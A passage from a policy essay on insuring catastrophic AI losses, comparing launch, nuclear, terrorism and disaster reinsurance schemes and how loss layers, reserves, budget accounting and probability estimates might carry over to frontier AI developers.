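If the FAA's figure is too low, taxpayers take on risk that insurers would have carried, and if it is too high, launch companies buy cover they do not need. FAA (2021) acknowledged to Congress that the figure's accuracy directly affects the chance that the government will pay. Congress had earlier told the agency to evaluate its method with both errors in mind, and GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the resulting review did not fully meet the requirements. No actual disaster has yet shown whether the figures are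 right. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches*, an earlier review, found that no claim from the public had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance in the United States, or in China, France and Russia, which promise to pay without limit.

The method works for rockets because physical limits let engineers estimate the size of even a one-in-100,000 accident. They know how much fuel the rocket carries, where the debris could fall and how many people live there. AI catastrophes have no such limits. In example B, the loss with a one-in-100,000 chance each year is $158 billion if *a* is 2 and $5 trillion if *a* is 1. A regulator could copy the launch regime's structure, with private cover below a set amount and conditional public money above it, but it would have to choose the amount by judgement or by how much cover insurers will sell.

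### Cash, loans, pledges and guarantees

A government could fund a scheme in four main ways, not all of which require holding cash in advance. They differ in what they cost before a loss, how fast they pay and how much victims can rely on them.

| Form | Cost before a loss | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | High, because the scheme needs the money from the start | Days | Politicians may spend it or cut premiums |
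| Borrowing authority | Little or none until the scheme uses it | Days, if the lender has agreed in advance | Someone must repay the loan |
| Callable pledges from industry | Low, because companies keep their money until the call | Weeks or months | The companies may fail in the same catastrophe |
| Government guarantee | No cash | Days with standing authority, months if the legislature must vote | A later government may limit or dispute it |

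The cost of a cash reserve depends heavily on who provides it. If private investors put up $10 billion and wanted to earn 6 percentage points a year more than the safe assets in which the scheme held their money, the scheme would have to pay them $600 million a year beyond what those assets earned. That is three times the expected payout at *a* = 1. A government could borrow the same $10 billion and put it in safe assets that earn about what it pays in interest. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026), in *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, base their case for a federal home-insurance reinsurer largely on this difference. They note that the price of reinsuring US catastrophes roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024. Government funding does not remove the risk, however, because taxpayers bear it without charging what investors would.

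Borrowing provides cash but does not absorb a loss. Florida's state reinsurer for hurricanes combines borrowing with reserves. In 2024 it had $7 billion in reserves, plus $3.25 billion from bonds it had sold in advance to have cash ready after a storm. Its maximum payout was $17 billion. It could raise the remainder by selling more bonds after a hurricane, up to almost $15 billion over 24 months, and repay investors through charges on insurance policies across the state. This works because millions of Floridians buy insurance every year. A scheme for AI catastrophes with $200 million of yearly premiums would need 250 years to repay a $50 billion loan, even without interest. The federal flood programme is already struggling with a smaller debt, having owed the Treasury $22.5 billion in March 2025.

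Pledges from developers have the opposite weakness, since they absorb the loss but may not produce the cash. A catastrophe large enough to trigger the pledges could ruin the company whose model caused it. Anthropic appears to have enough cash to cover a $10 billion pledge, but it has promised suppliers of computing power far more than it holds, and in a bankruptcy the scheme would have to share what was left with them and other creditors. The government could ask each developer for a bank letter of credit or assets held in trust, but the developer would then lose much of the saving that makes pledges attractive.

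A federal guarantee can serve as capital on the day of a disaster only if the law already provides the money to pay claims. The FHA's authority to draw on the Treasury is permanent and has no fixed limit, so lenders can expect prompt payment. The federal promise to cover damage from rocket launches lacks this authority, so if the damage exceeded the launch company's insurance, an injured person would have to wait for Congress to vote the money.

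### What a reserve should hold

A scheme that builds up cash must invest it, and technology shares would be one of the worst choices. Suppose the scheme held $10 billion of them when a leading AI model caused a catastrophe, and the shares lost 40% of their value. It would have $6 billion left when it needed $10 billion to pay for the median catastrophe at *a* = 1. The Nasdaq index fell much further between 2000 and 2002, losing more than three-quarters of its value. The scheme would also have to sell its shares while other investors were selling theirs.

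A fund that tracks the whole US stock market would reduce this problem but not solve it, because technology companies make up so much of the market. Bonds from companies that build data centres carry the same risk, as would the developers' own shares if a government accepted them in place of premiums. Developers might like paying in shares, since issuing them uses no cash, but the shares would be worth least when the scheme needed them. A government that owned a large stake in a developer would also have a reason to treat it leniently.

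Government bonds are the usual alternative, and they hold their value better in a crisis. But when a government's own scheme buys them, one part of the government owes money to another. In 2002 GAO described the FHA fund's resources as primarily Treasury securities that the fund cannot sell on the market. To pay a $7 billion loss from such a fund, the Treasury must redeem $7 billion of bonds with money from taxes or new borrowing. It would have to raise the same amount then if the fund did not exist.

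The fund is still useful because its balance gives the scheme a legal right to spend without a new vote and shows how much the industry has contributed. The premiums may also have reduced government borrowing in earlier years, provided that ministers did not treat them as spare money. A large country that can borrow easily after a disaster may need no more than such a fund. A smaller country, whose borrowing costs could jump after a disaster, would gain more by holding foreign bonds.

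### How budgets record the promise

Budget rules can make a scheme look cheap or expensive without changing what it does. A government can record cash as it moves, the expected cost of its promises, or their fair value, which is what private investors would charge to take them over. Suppose the scheme in example B pays for catastrophes up to $100 billion and *a* is 1, so its expected payout is $200 million a year. Suppose also that private investors would want $600 million a year to bear the same risk. The budget would show these results for a year without a catastrophe:

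| Accounting basis | Scheme charges $200 million | Scheme charges nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Gain of $200 million | No effect |
| Expected cost | No effect | Cost of $200 million |
| Fair value | Cost of $400 million | Cost of $600 million |

The US government records most of its insurance programmes on a cash basis, so over ten years the scheme would have a 90% chance of showing a $2 billion gain, even though its premiums only match its expected losses. A free indemnity would appear to cost nothing until the year of the disaster, when the average bill would be $20 billion. Cash accounting therefore favours promises with no premium and no reserve, the kind most likely to leave a later government with a large bill.

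Loans and loan guarantees follow different rules. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, agencies record the expected lifetime cost when they make the commitment and update it every year. The FHA's mortgage insurance falls under this law, which is why the $1.7 billion appeared in 2013, before the losses did. Congress could apply the same treatment to an AI scheme, but agencies would then have to estimate a cost that depends on the same unknown tail index as the capital requirement.

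Economists disagree about fair value. Its supporters argue that taxpayers bear real risk, especially if catastrophes coincide with recessions, when tax revenue is falling. Its critics answer that the budget would include an extra $400 million a year that the government never pays anyone. The Congressional Budget Office publishes fair-value estimates for federal credit programmes alongside the official figures. For an AI scheme, the fair-value figure would be especially uncertain, because hardly anyone sells cover of this size and there is no market price to copy.

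### The INSURE Act and US Re

US Senator Adam Schiff's INSURE Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would give a federal reinsurance programme for natural disasters $50 billion of public capital. According to Insurance Journal's *Senator Schiff Brings Back Idea of Federal Reinsurance Program* (2025), the programme would take over an insurer's losses above a threshold, which could be no more than 40% of the insurer's probable maximum loss for each type of disaster. In return, insurers would have to cover all natural disasters and invest in preventing losses.

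In example B, $50 billion of capital would cover at least nine in ten catastrophes in full at any of the three tail indices, so it is a plausible starting point for AI. The threshold, 40% of the probable maximum loss, would be harder to transfer to AI. If officials defined the probable maximum loss as the 99.5% quantile, the threshold would be $2.8 billion to $4 billion, and the government would pay in every catastrophe. With the 99.9% quantile, the threshold could be from $6.3 billion to $20 billion. Insurers can estimate probable maximum losses for hurricanes because modelling companies have studied storms for decades, but for AI they would be guessing.

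Collier and colleagues published their plan for US Re in March 2026 through the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. US Re would sell reinsurance for only the most extreme losses on home insurance. It would pay first from its own reserves. For losses beyond those reserves, the Treasury would transfer money to it under insurance-like contracts, at a price that covers the expected loss and the cost of providing funds quickly. For the very largest losses, US Re might borrow from the Treasury and repay later. Collier and colleagues do not propose a size for any of these layers, because insurers do not publish enough data on their reinsurance contracts.

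In an AI catastrophe, this order of payment would put the largest losses on the loan, and a scheme with few customers could never repay them. A better order would put loans in the middle, for amounts that the industry could repay within a few years, and cover extreme losses with transfers that nobody has to repay. Another bill, from the Florida congressman Jared Moskowitz, avoids the problem by lending to states, which have the power to tax. The Treasury would pay states after a disaster, and the states would repay it over ten years, according to The Royal Gazette's *US Bill revives push for federal disaster-risk backstop*.

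Private insurers and reinsurers oppose these plans. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association says that the INSURE Act would make people in low-risk states subsidise those in high-risk ones and lead to federal bailouts. Its vice president Dave Snyder told Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026) that US Re ignores the real causes of high prices, such as growing risk, weak building codes and abusive lawsuits. *Reinsurance Association of America rejects ‘US Re’ proposal* (Musselwhite, 2026) quotes the association's president, Tracey Laws, as saying that actual losses, not reinsurance costs, drive premiums. The Reinsurance Association represents companies whose prices US Re is meant to undercut.

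The evidence is against Laws on the narrow point. Keys and Mulder found that rising reinsurance prices between 2017 and 2024 added about 15% to average home premiums, beyond the increase in expected losses. Australia's public reinsurer for cyclones cut premiums by 21%, according to a 2024 study by Solomon that Collier and colleagues cite. The objection about subsidies is stronger. It applies whenever a public scheme charges some customers too little, and Collier and colleagues themselves warn that political pressure could push US Re's prices below the true risk.

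That danger would be greater with AI. Private reinsurers add a charge for uncertainty when they cannot tell how likely an extreme loss is. Collier and colleagues expect US Re to reduce or drop this charge, since no hurricane could bankrupt the federal government. US Re could still check its estimate of the expected loss against several competing hurricane models. An AI scheme that dropped the charge would have only its own choice of *a* to rely on. If officials chose 2 when the true value was 1, the scheme would charge $98 million a year for a risk that costs $200 million a year, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for 2.

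## Dividing a loss among developers, insurers, the industry and the state

A public scheme for AI needs less capital if other parties pay part of each loss before the state does. Schemes usually do this by dividing the loss into layers and assigning each to a different payer, as the town's fire insurer did with its reinsurer and the government.

### How layering works

A layer has a lower and an upper limit. If it runs from *A* to *B* and the loss is *L*, its payer owes

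min(*L*, *B*) − min(*L*, *A*)

A payer that covers the part of a loss between *A* and *B* owes nothing when the loss stays below *A* and never owes more than *B* − *A*. For example, a scheme could assign the first $1 billion of an AI catastrophe to the developer whose model caused it and the next $1 billion to that developer's insurers. All the frontier developers together would pay the part from $2 billion to $15 billion, and the state would pay the part from $15 billion to $100 billion. A $40 billion catastrophe would then cost the developer $1 billion, its insurers $1 billion, the industry $13 billion and the state $25 billion.

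The developer pays first because it decides how carefully to test and release its models, and it would have less reason to take care if somebody else paid from the first dollar. Insurers come next because they can inspect a developer, attach conditions to its cover and process thousands of claims, but they limit how much they will risk on one event. The industry comes third because it can promise large sums without setting them aside, and its shareholders and customers have profited from the technology, so it seems fair that they pay before taxpayers do. The state goes last because only it can borrow tens of billions of dollars the week after a disaster.

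Because the state pays last, it pays rarely, but it covers the part of the loss that is hardest to estimate. The table applies these layers to example B, in which a catastrophe costs at least $5 billion, and shows each payer's average cost per catastrophe.

| Tail index *a* | Developer and its insurers, first $2 billion | Industry, $2 billion to $15 billion | State, $15 billion to $100 billion | Nobody assigned, above $100 billion |
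|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1.2 | $2.0 billion | $7.9 billion | $6.3 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $8.5 billion | $9.5 billion | infinite |

As the tail index *a* falls from 2 to 1, the industry's average cost rises by about a third and the state's rises almost sevenfold. The share of catastrophes in which the state would pay rises from 11% to 33%. The developers could therefore agree on a fair price for their own layer without settling the argument about *a*, but the state could not do the same for its layer.

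Two payers can also share a layer. If an insurer pays 20 cents of every dollar of loss above its own layer and the state pays the other 80, the insurer still has a reason to resist inflated claims.

### Price-Anderson

Most AI proposals copy the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. The operator of each large commercial reactor site must buy $500 million of liability cover, which it gets from American Nuclear Insurers, an association of insurance companies. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must pay a retrospective premium, which is charged only after a loss, of up to $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, these premiums could raise $15 billion, bringing the total cover to about $15.5 billion. Operators can owe up to 5% more to help with claims and legal costs.

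The industry layer has never paid anything. The worst accident at a US nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

If the industry layer were needed, its money would arrive slowly. No operator owes more than about $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and the first year would bring in only $2.3 billion. To pay victims sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress for the money, or for permission to borrow it from the Treasury, and recover it from operators later. The Commission also requires operators to show that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an operator still defaults, the government covers its premium and can seek repayment from the operator.

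For large commercial reactors, the Price-Anderson Act has no federal layer above the two private ones, although several AI papers describe one. Trout and colleagues call the government the third tier of the nuclear scheme, and CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind both private layers. The Act caps everyone's combined liability for an accident at the total of the two private layers. If the damage is greater, the President must send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress has undertaken to do whatever it judges necessary to compensate the public in full. It has also reserved the right to raise the money from reactor operators. After a $40 billion accident, victims would have a legal claim to about $15.5 billion, and compensation for the other $24.5 billion would depend on further action by Congress.

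The federal government originally provided most of the accident cover for US nuclear reactors. In 1957 private insurers offered $60 million of cover, and the government promised to indemnify operators for another $500 million. In 1975 Congress decided to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, which regulators set at $5 million per reactor. By 1982 the country had 80 licensed reactors. Their premiums of $400 million, plus $160 million of private insurance, equalled the original $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors fell to zero. The indemnity still covers the Energy Department's contractors and small and university reactors.

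The nuclear history therefore supports an industry pool that gradually takes over from the state. It offers less support for a permanent federal layer. A country that copied the current nuclear law for AI would owe victims nothing for losses above the pool's limit.

The cap on liability is the most disputed feature to copy. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants developers to carry strict liability for AI catastrophes, so that victims need not prove fault. Victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap what it owed. Insurers will not sell affordable cover for unlimited liability, and bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so victims lose little compensation if the cap is well above the developer's means. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

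The size of the cap matters much more than the principle. In example B, one catastrophe in 1,600 would exceed $200 billion if *a* is 2, and one in 40 if *a* is 1. A cap at the nuclear scheme's $15.5 billion would leave victims short in 10% of catastrophes if *a* is 2 and in 32% if *a* is 1.

### The US terrorism programme

Under the federal terrorism programme, the state shares losses directly with individual insurers, and there is no industry fund in between. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. After an attack, insurers pay the claims and ask the Treasury to reimburse a share. The Treasury does so only if it has certified the attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million that year.

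Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the types of insurance the programme covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion in those premiums and faces $1.4 billion of claims. Its deductible is $400 million. Of the remaining $1 billion, the government pays $800 million and the insurer pays $200 million. The government and the insurers together pay no more than $100 billion a year, and policyholders bear any losses beyond that.

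Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Congress relies instead on recoupment, which recovers the money afterwards through charges on policyholders. If the losses that insurers bore themselves fall below a threshold, which has been above $40 billion since 2020, the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid, up to the gap between those losses and the threshold. In the example it would collect $1.12 billion. The charge falls on all commercial customers in the covered types of insurance, including those who declined terrorism cover. If insurers bore more than the threshold, recovery is optional, so taxpayers are most likely to get their money back after a moderate attack and least likely after an enormous one.

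Congress created the programme in 2002 as a temporary measure and has extended it repeatedly. The extension passed in 2019 runs until 31 December 2027. Congress has also shifted more of the loss to insurers by cutting the federal share from 90% to 80% and raising the deductible from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20%. This is evidence that a state can withdraw part of a backstop once private insurers return. Insurers still pay nothing for the protection at the start of each year, and Trout and colleagues call it a subsidy that has probably made insurers less careful. The Treasury does get information in return, because it requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the Treasury to extend this exercise to AI.

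If this design were copied for AI, the deductible would be too small, because insurers sell little AI cover and the deductible would be only 20% of their AI premiums. An insurer with $100 million of AI premiums and $1 billion of AI claims would have a deductible of $20 million. In total, the insurer would pay $216 million and the government $784 million. Basing the deductible on all the insurer's commercial premiums would fix this, but an insurer might then refuse to sell any AI cover, because one bad policy could cost it this much larger deductible.

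Federal money would therefore have to come with a duty to offer cover, as it does for terrorism. Otherwise the government would be reinsuring policies that exclude AI. The duty would also have to apply to professional liability insurance, the type of policy most likely to pay when an AI system gives bad advice. Congress removed most of that insurance from the terrorism programme in 2005.

### Pool Re

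For terrorism losses, Britain puts a reserve fund between its insurers and the state. The fund belongs to Pool Re, a mutual owned by the insurers that sell commercial property cover. Members must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asks. A customer cannot insure only its most exposed buildings, which limits adverse selection. Members bear the first part of each loss and pay Pool Re to cover the rest.

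Pool Re has saved roughly £7 billion and buys more than £2 billion of further cover from private reinsurers. If all of that ran out, the Treasury would pay the remaining claims, without a fixed limit, and recover the money from Pool Re's later income. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this promise. Since 1993, Pool Re has paid claims for more than a dozen attacks and has never had to call on the Treasury.

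That £7 billion came from thirty years of premiums paid by property owners across Britain, in a period with few very large attacks. An AI scheme would have far fewer customers, and the one in example B would need decades of premiums to build its capital. Until then the scheme would depend almost entirely on the Treasury's promise, so in practice it would be a government guarantee with a small fund attached.

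Pool Re and the US terrorism programme also differ from Price-Anderson in whom they insure. A terrorism policy mostly pays the owner of a bombed building, who did nothing to cause the attack, while a nuclear policy pays the people the policyholder harmed. Frontier developers, like reactor operators, may cause the harm their insurance covers, so the layers have to keep them careful as well as pay victims. A separate scheme modelled on Pool Re could cover businesses harmed by an AI failure and pay them without first establishing which developer was responsible.

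### Layers proposed for AI

The AI proposals generally have private money pay first and the state last. They differ on what should come in between, and hardly any specify how large the layers should be.

Trout and colleagues would combine ordinary insurers, a mutual owned by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. If the government committed to the backstop in advance, it could ask for something in return, such as security requirements, incident disclosure or a share of the premiums. They draw the combination as a coverage tower, but they describe its proportions as illustrative, so the diagram doesn't specify how much each part would cover.

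Catastrophe bonds pass part of a loss to investors. The investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. The money is held in a trust, so it is available even if the disaster bankrupts the developer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that these bonds can cover the gap that insurers leave and push developers towards tougher safety standards.

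Experience suggests that the bonds would form a thin layer. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, because holding money in a trust is expensive. Pool Re's first terrorism bond, in 2019, raised £75 million, equal to about 1% of its fund. Investors would also have to pay experts to assess a risk that developers understand much better than investors do.

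CSIS wants Congress to design a federal backstop now and activate it later. Federal money would cover losses only after industry money had been used, so developers and insurers would still lose something in every disaster. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with rough amounts of $500 million for private retention and the low tens of billions for an industry pool. In the report by Trout and colleagues, however, $500 million is the private layer for nuclear power, alongside an industry layer of about $13 billion. The amounts for AI are carried over from nuclear power, and nobody has derived them from an estimate of AI losses. In example B, $500 million is a tenth of the smallest catastrophe.

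CSIS wants Congress to wait for loss data before authorising a backstop, because otherwise it would be authorising one "in the dark". Incident data would help to set the lower layers, which would pay for losses common enough to be counted. It would help little with the state's layer at the top, because no record of realistic length is enough to estimate the tail index, so Congress would still face this problem in 2035.

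In example B, a promise to pay losses from $15 billion to $100 billion has an expected cost of $14 million to $95 million every year, whether or not a catastrophe happens. CSIS also says that if AI proves insurable, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing, but it would only look that way afterwards.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, a risk pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The tiers resemble those of the nuclear scheme, but Stetler's pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, while the nuclear pool covers only catastrophes. If the industry pool did not pay for catastrophes, the state's layer in the hypothetical scheme would start at $2 billion instead of $15 billion. The state would then pay in every catastrophe, and its average cost would rise from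 $1.4–9.5 billion to $7.8–18 billion. Stetler does not specify where one tier ends and the next begins, although those boundaries determine how much taxpayers would pay.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) leaves out the industry layer for the worst risks. The government would indemnify developers for uninsurable losses, and developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees that rose with their risk. This avoids relying on developers to pay after a disaster, but taxpayers would bear any loss that the fees did not account for.

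At the opposite end, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would leave the loss entirely with the industry. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Suppose the damage is $60 billion and the developer at fault can pay $20 billion. The others owe $40 billion, and one with a 30% share pays $12 billion. Friedman would set the shares by riskiness, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI, much as the US deposit insurer charges riskier banks more. Developers would then have a reason to reduce their own risk even if a rival was more likely to cause the disaster.

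By default, Friedman has other developers pay only once the developer at fault has exhausted its own money, because this leaves it with the most to lose. But its bankruptcy could also cause harm, for example if a hostile buyer acquired its technology. Friedman therefore also considers having the others pay earlier, when losses reach a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a public authority decides they should. To discourage carelessness under these earlier triggers, the developer could receive the money as a loan from its rivals, or lose access to government grants.

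The proposal sets no dollar amounts and no cap on what a company could owe. It is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay the customers of failed insurers, but most states cap the yearly charge on each surviving insurer at about 2% of its premiums, and they also cap the payment on each claim. Without a similar cap on charges, a developer could not tell its lenders how much it might have to pay for a rival's mistake.

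Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose that the developers form a mutual insurer before anything goes wrong. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Pooling would also increase cover. If five developers each pledged $3 billion, the victims of any one of them could claim up to $15 billion instead of $3 billion, provided that only one disaster happened at a time and all five could still pay. If each pledged only $100 million, the pool would cover just a tenth of the smallest catastrophe, and the mutual would be mainly a safety club rather than an insurer.

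### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Price-Anderson spreads its industry layer over 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. If five developers shared the $13 billion industry layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, or $3.25 billion if the developer at fault had failed. A nuclear company can face a similar bill because it can own many reactors. The largest US operator has about twenty and could owe more than $3 billion. Payments of that size also look manageable for the biggest AI developers, especially over several years.

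A larger layer would be more fragile. Suppose the industry had to pay the part of a loss between $2 billion and $50 billion. Five developers would owe $9.6 billion each. If the one at fault failed, the other four would owe $12 billion each, and two more failures would raise each share to $16 billion and then $24 billion. Under an uncapped rule like Friedman's, every failure makes the next one more likely. Price-Anderson avoids this by fixing the maximum for each reactor and having the government cover defaults. A government that copied the guarantee would take on the risk that AI developers fail together, and it should count that risk as part of its own layer.

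A catastrophe caused by one company's model could easily damage every developer, because customers might abandon the others' models too and investors might sell their shares. This would hurt a developer worth $500 billion but not ruin it. If its value fell by 40%, it could still raise $12 billion by issuing new shares worth 4% of the company. A developer worth $60 billion whose value fell by 80% would be worth only $12 billion, so a $12 billion bill would take all of it. The industry layer would therefore depend mainly on companies such as Google, which has a large income from advertising. Those companies would be guaranteeing the debts of smaller rivals that earn almost all their income from AI.

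The 2011 Fukushima disaster left the plant's owner, Tepco, with liabilities it could not pay, and Japan went on to shut down all its other reactors. The government created a compensation body, lent it money and made the other nuclear operators contribute. In 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into Tepco and took control of the company. The other operators were able to keep paying even while their reactors stood idle, because they were regional utilities that could recover costs from electricity customers who had almost no alternative. AI developers have no captive customers, so Japan's experience is better evidence that a state will rescue the company at fault than that its competitors can afford to.

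The scheme would also have to define a frontier developer. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that CSIS describes, defines one as a company that builds cutting-edge models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company, or a foreign one with no US business, could cause a catastrophe without having been required to contribute to the pool. The pool's members would then either pay for the damage or leave the state to compensate the victims.

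### Whether developers would watch one another

Supporters of an industry layer answer that a small group is an advantage, because each member cares more about the others' safety. The owner of one reactor pays about 1 cent of every dollar in the nuclear industry layer, while one of five AI developers would pay 20 cents, so preventing a rival's accident would save it twenty times as much. Friedman argues that even moral hazard becomes useful here. If the scheme makes one developer reckless, its rivals, rather than the public, pay for the recklessness, so they have more reason to stop it.

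The nuclear industry polices itself. After Three Mile Island, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent, INPO forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by giving the company's board and the regulator warnings that the two had ignored. A Substack essay by aashishreddy attributes INPO's creation partly to retrospective premiums, because operators saw that another company's negligence could cost them money.

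It is doubtful that retrospective premiums led nuclear operators to found INPO. Operators had owed these premiums since the 1970s, but they founded INPO only in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, a small sum compared with the cost of a power plant. Fear for the industry's survival is a better explanation. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. It argues that AI companies are similarly vulnerable to one another's mistakes, which would give them a reason to watch each other with or without shared liability. It also concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than models.

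Rivalry among AI developers is a further obstacle. Utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn valuable secrets. Friedman's counterexample is large American law firms, which compete fiercely and still insure one another through mutuals. But a law firm's mutual reviews how partners handle conflicts of interest and deadlines, which reveals much less than a review of an unreleased model would. The mutual could reduce the problem by employing its own inspectors. If five dominant companies agreed on safety rules, they might also use them to keep out new competitors, so the antitrust exemption that Friedman suggests would need limits.

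Supporters of a developers' mutual point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear operators own. NEIL shows that companies with a dangerous technology can insure one another for decades, buy reinsurance together and enforce standards, which NEIL does by requiring its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants and for the cost of long shutdowns, not for harm to the public. Its record is therefore little evidence of whether a mutual could pay tens of billions of dollars to strangers.

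NEIL's influence over its members also depends on the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each operator to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up its own site, so an operator that lost its cover would have to replace it or stop running its reactor. An AI developer that disliked its mutual's rules could leave and insure itself, unless the law required it to hold cover that only a strict insurer would sell.

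## Estimating probabilities without a claims record

Whoever agrees to cover a layer of AI losses needs to know roughly how often they will have to pay. Insurers normally estimate this from past claims. A car insurer with a million customers sees tens of thousands of accidents a year, and next year's cars and drivers will be much like this year's.

A scheme for AI catastrophes would have hardly any claims to learn from. If a country went ten years without a catastrophe, that record would rule out only an annual chance above 26%, by the usual 95% standard. The record would be 90% likely if the annual chance were 1%, as in example B, and 99% likely if it were 0.1%, so it would barely help distinguish the two. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. In practice it changes so fast that old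 claims soon stop being useful, and claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, according to Trout and colleagues.

There is also no complete list of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what treating it costs. Some possible AI disasters have not occurred to anyone, so nobody can give them a probability. Researchers have proposed using disaster scenarios, expert surveys, bond prices and safety tests to produce the missing estimates.

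### Scenario exercises

The US Treasury already requires larger insurers in the federal terrorism programme to estimate what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. It writes a new scenario each year (Federal Register, 2026). Since 2017 it has also required all insurers in the programme to report data every year, except those with less than $10 million of relevant premiums.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets out a hypothetical attack for insurers to estimate their losses from. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast hits eleven data centres and a substation. At the same time, malware shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours and the last quarter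 after a week. The Treasury specifies the damage, including the share of buildings lost at each distance and the share of insured workers killed (40%). Each insurer adds up the claims under its own policies and divides the total among its customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government. The Treasury expects the whole form to take about 90 hours.

Insurers' answers to the Ashburn question add up to about $14.6 billion of insured losses, according to figures in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Nearly nine-tenths of that falls on cyber policies. The government would pay $4.8 billion and recover it later through surcharges on policyholders. The $14.6 billion may overstate the cost of a single attack, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume an attack on whichever cloud provider would cost it most, and insurers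 may have picked different ones. The choice of disaster matters even more, since the previous year's scenario, in Newark, produced losses of only $1.5 billion.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run the same exercise for AI. They argue that insurers have the staff and habits to estimate what a scenario would cost, which military war games lack, and that officials could learn from the scenarios alone which weaknesses to fix. The exercise would also be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version could tell each insurer to assume that the model most of its customers rely on had failed. The insurer in example A would first have to find out which models its customers use, which would be useful in itself. It would then discover that one failure could cost it $5 billion, a loss that its claims records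 would not show in 99 years out of 100.

Carpenter and colleagues cite official reports that the terrorism insurance market has become healthier as evidence that the exercise works. But those reports assess the whole programme, which attracts insurers mainly because the government pays most of their losses after a large attack. The market would probably have recovered without the scenarios.

A more serious limitation is that the Treasury asks what an attack would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is. The insurer in example A would learn the $5 billion cost but not the 1% probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the exercise regularly. They recommend keeping the groups independent. A team that did both jobs might write only scenarios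 it knew how to price.

They also expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by giving far-fetched stories low probabilities, but the scenarios could instead make those fears worse. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, and these scenarios would be detailed on purpose. The estimates would also leave out disasters that no team imagined, which would lower the total. Nobody knows which error would be larger.

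The Treasury has tried to attach probabilities to cyberattacks, using a computer model that simulates each attack 10,000 times. In one simulation, ransomware spreads through a widely used operating system, and 61 insurers would lose $3.3 billion on their policies in a 1-in-100 year and $49.2 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. Fitting example B's formula to those two figures gives a tail index of about 0.85. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for an attack on an email provider and 1.4 for one on a company that issues security certificates for websites, though both cover smaller groups of insurers. An index below 1 would mean an infinite average loss if policies had no limits, and these values fall on both sides of that threshold. The model therefore leaves it uncertain how heavy the tail is, even though cyberattacks have a real history, including the WannaCry worm that hit about 300,000 computers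 in 2017.

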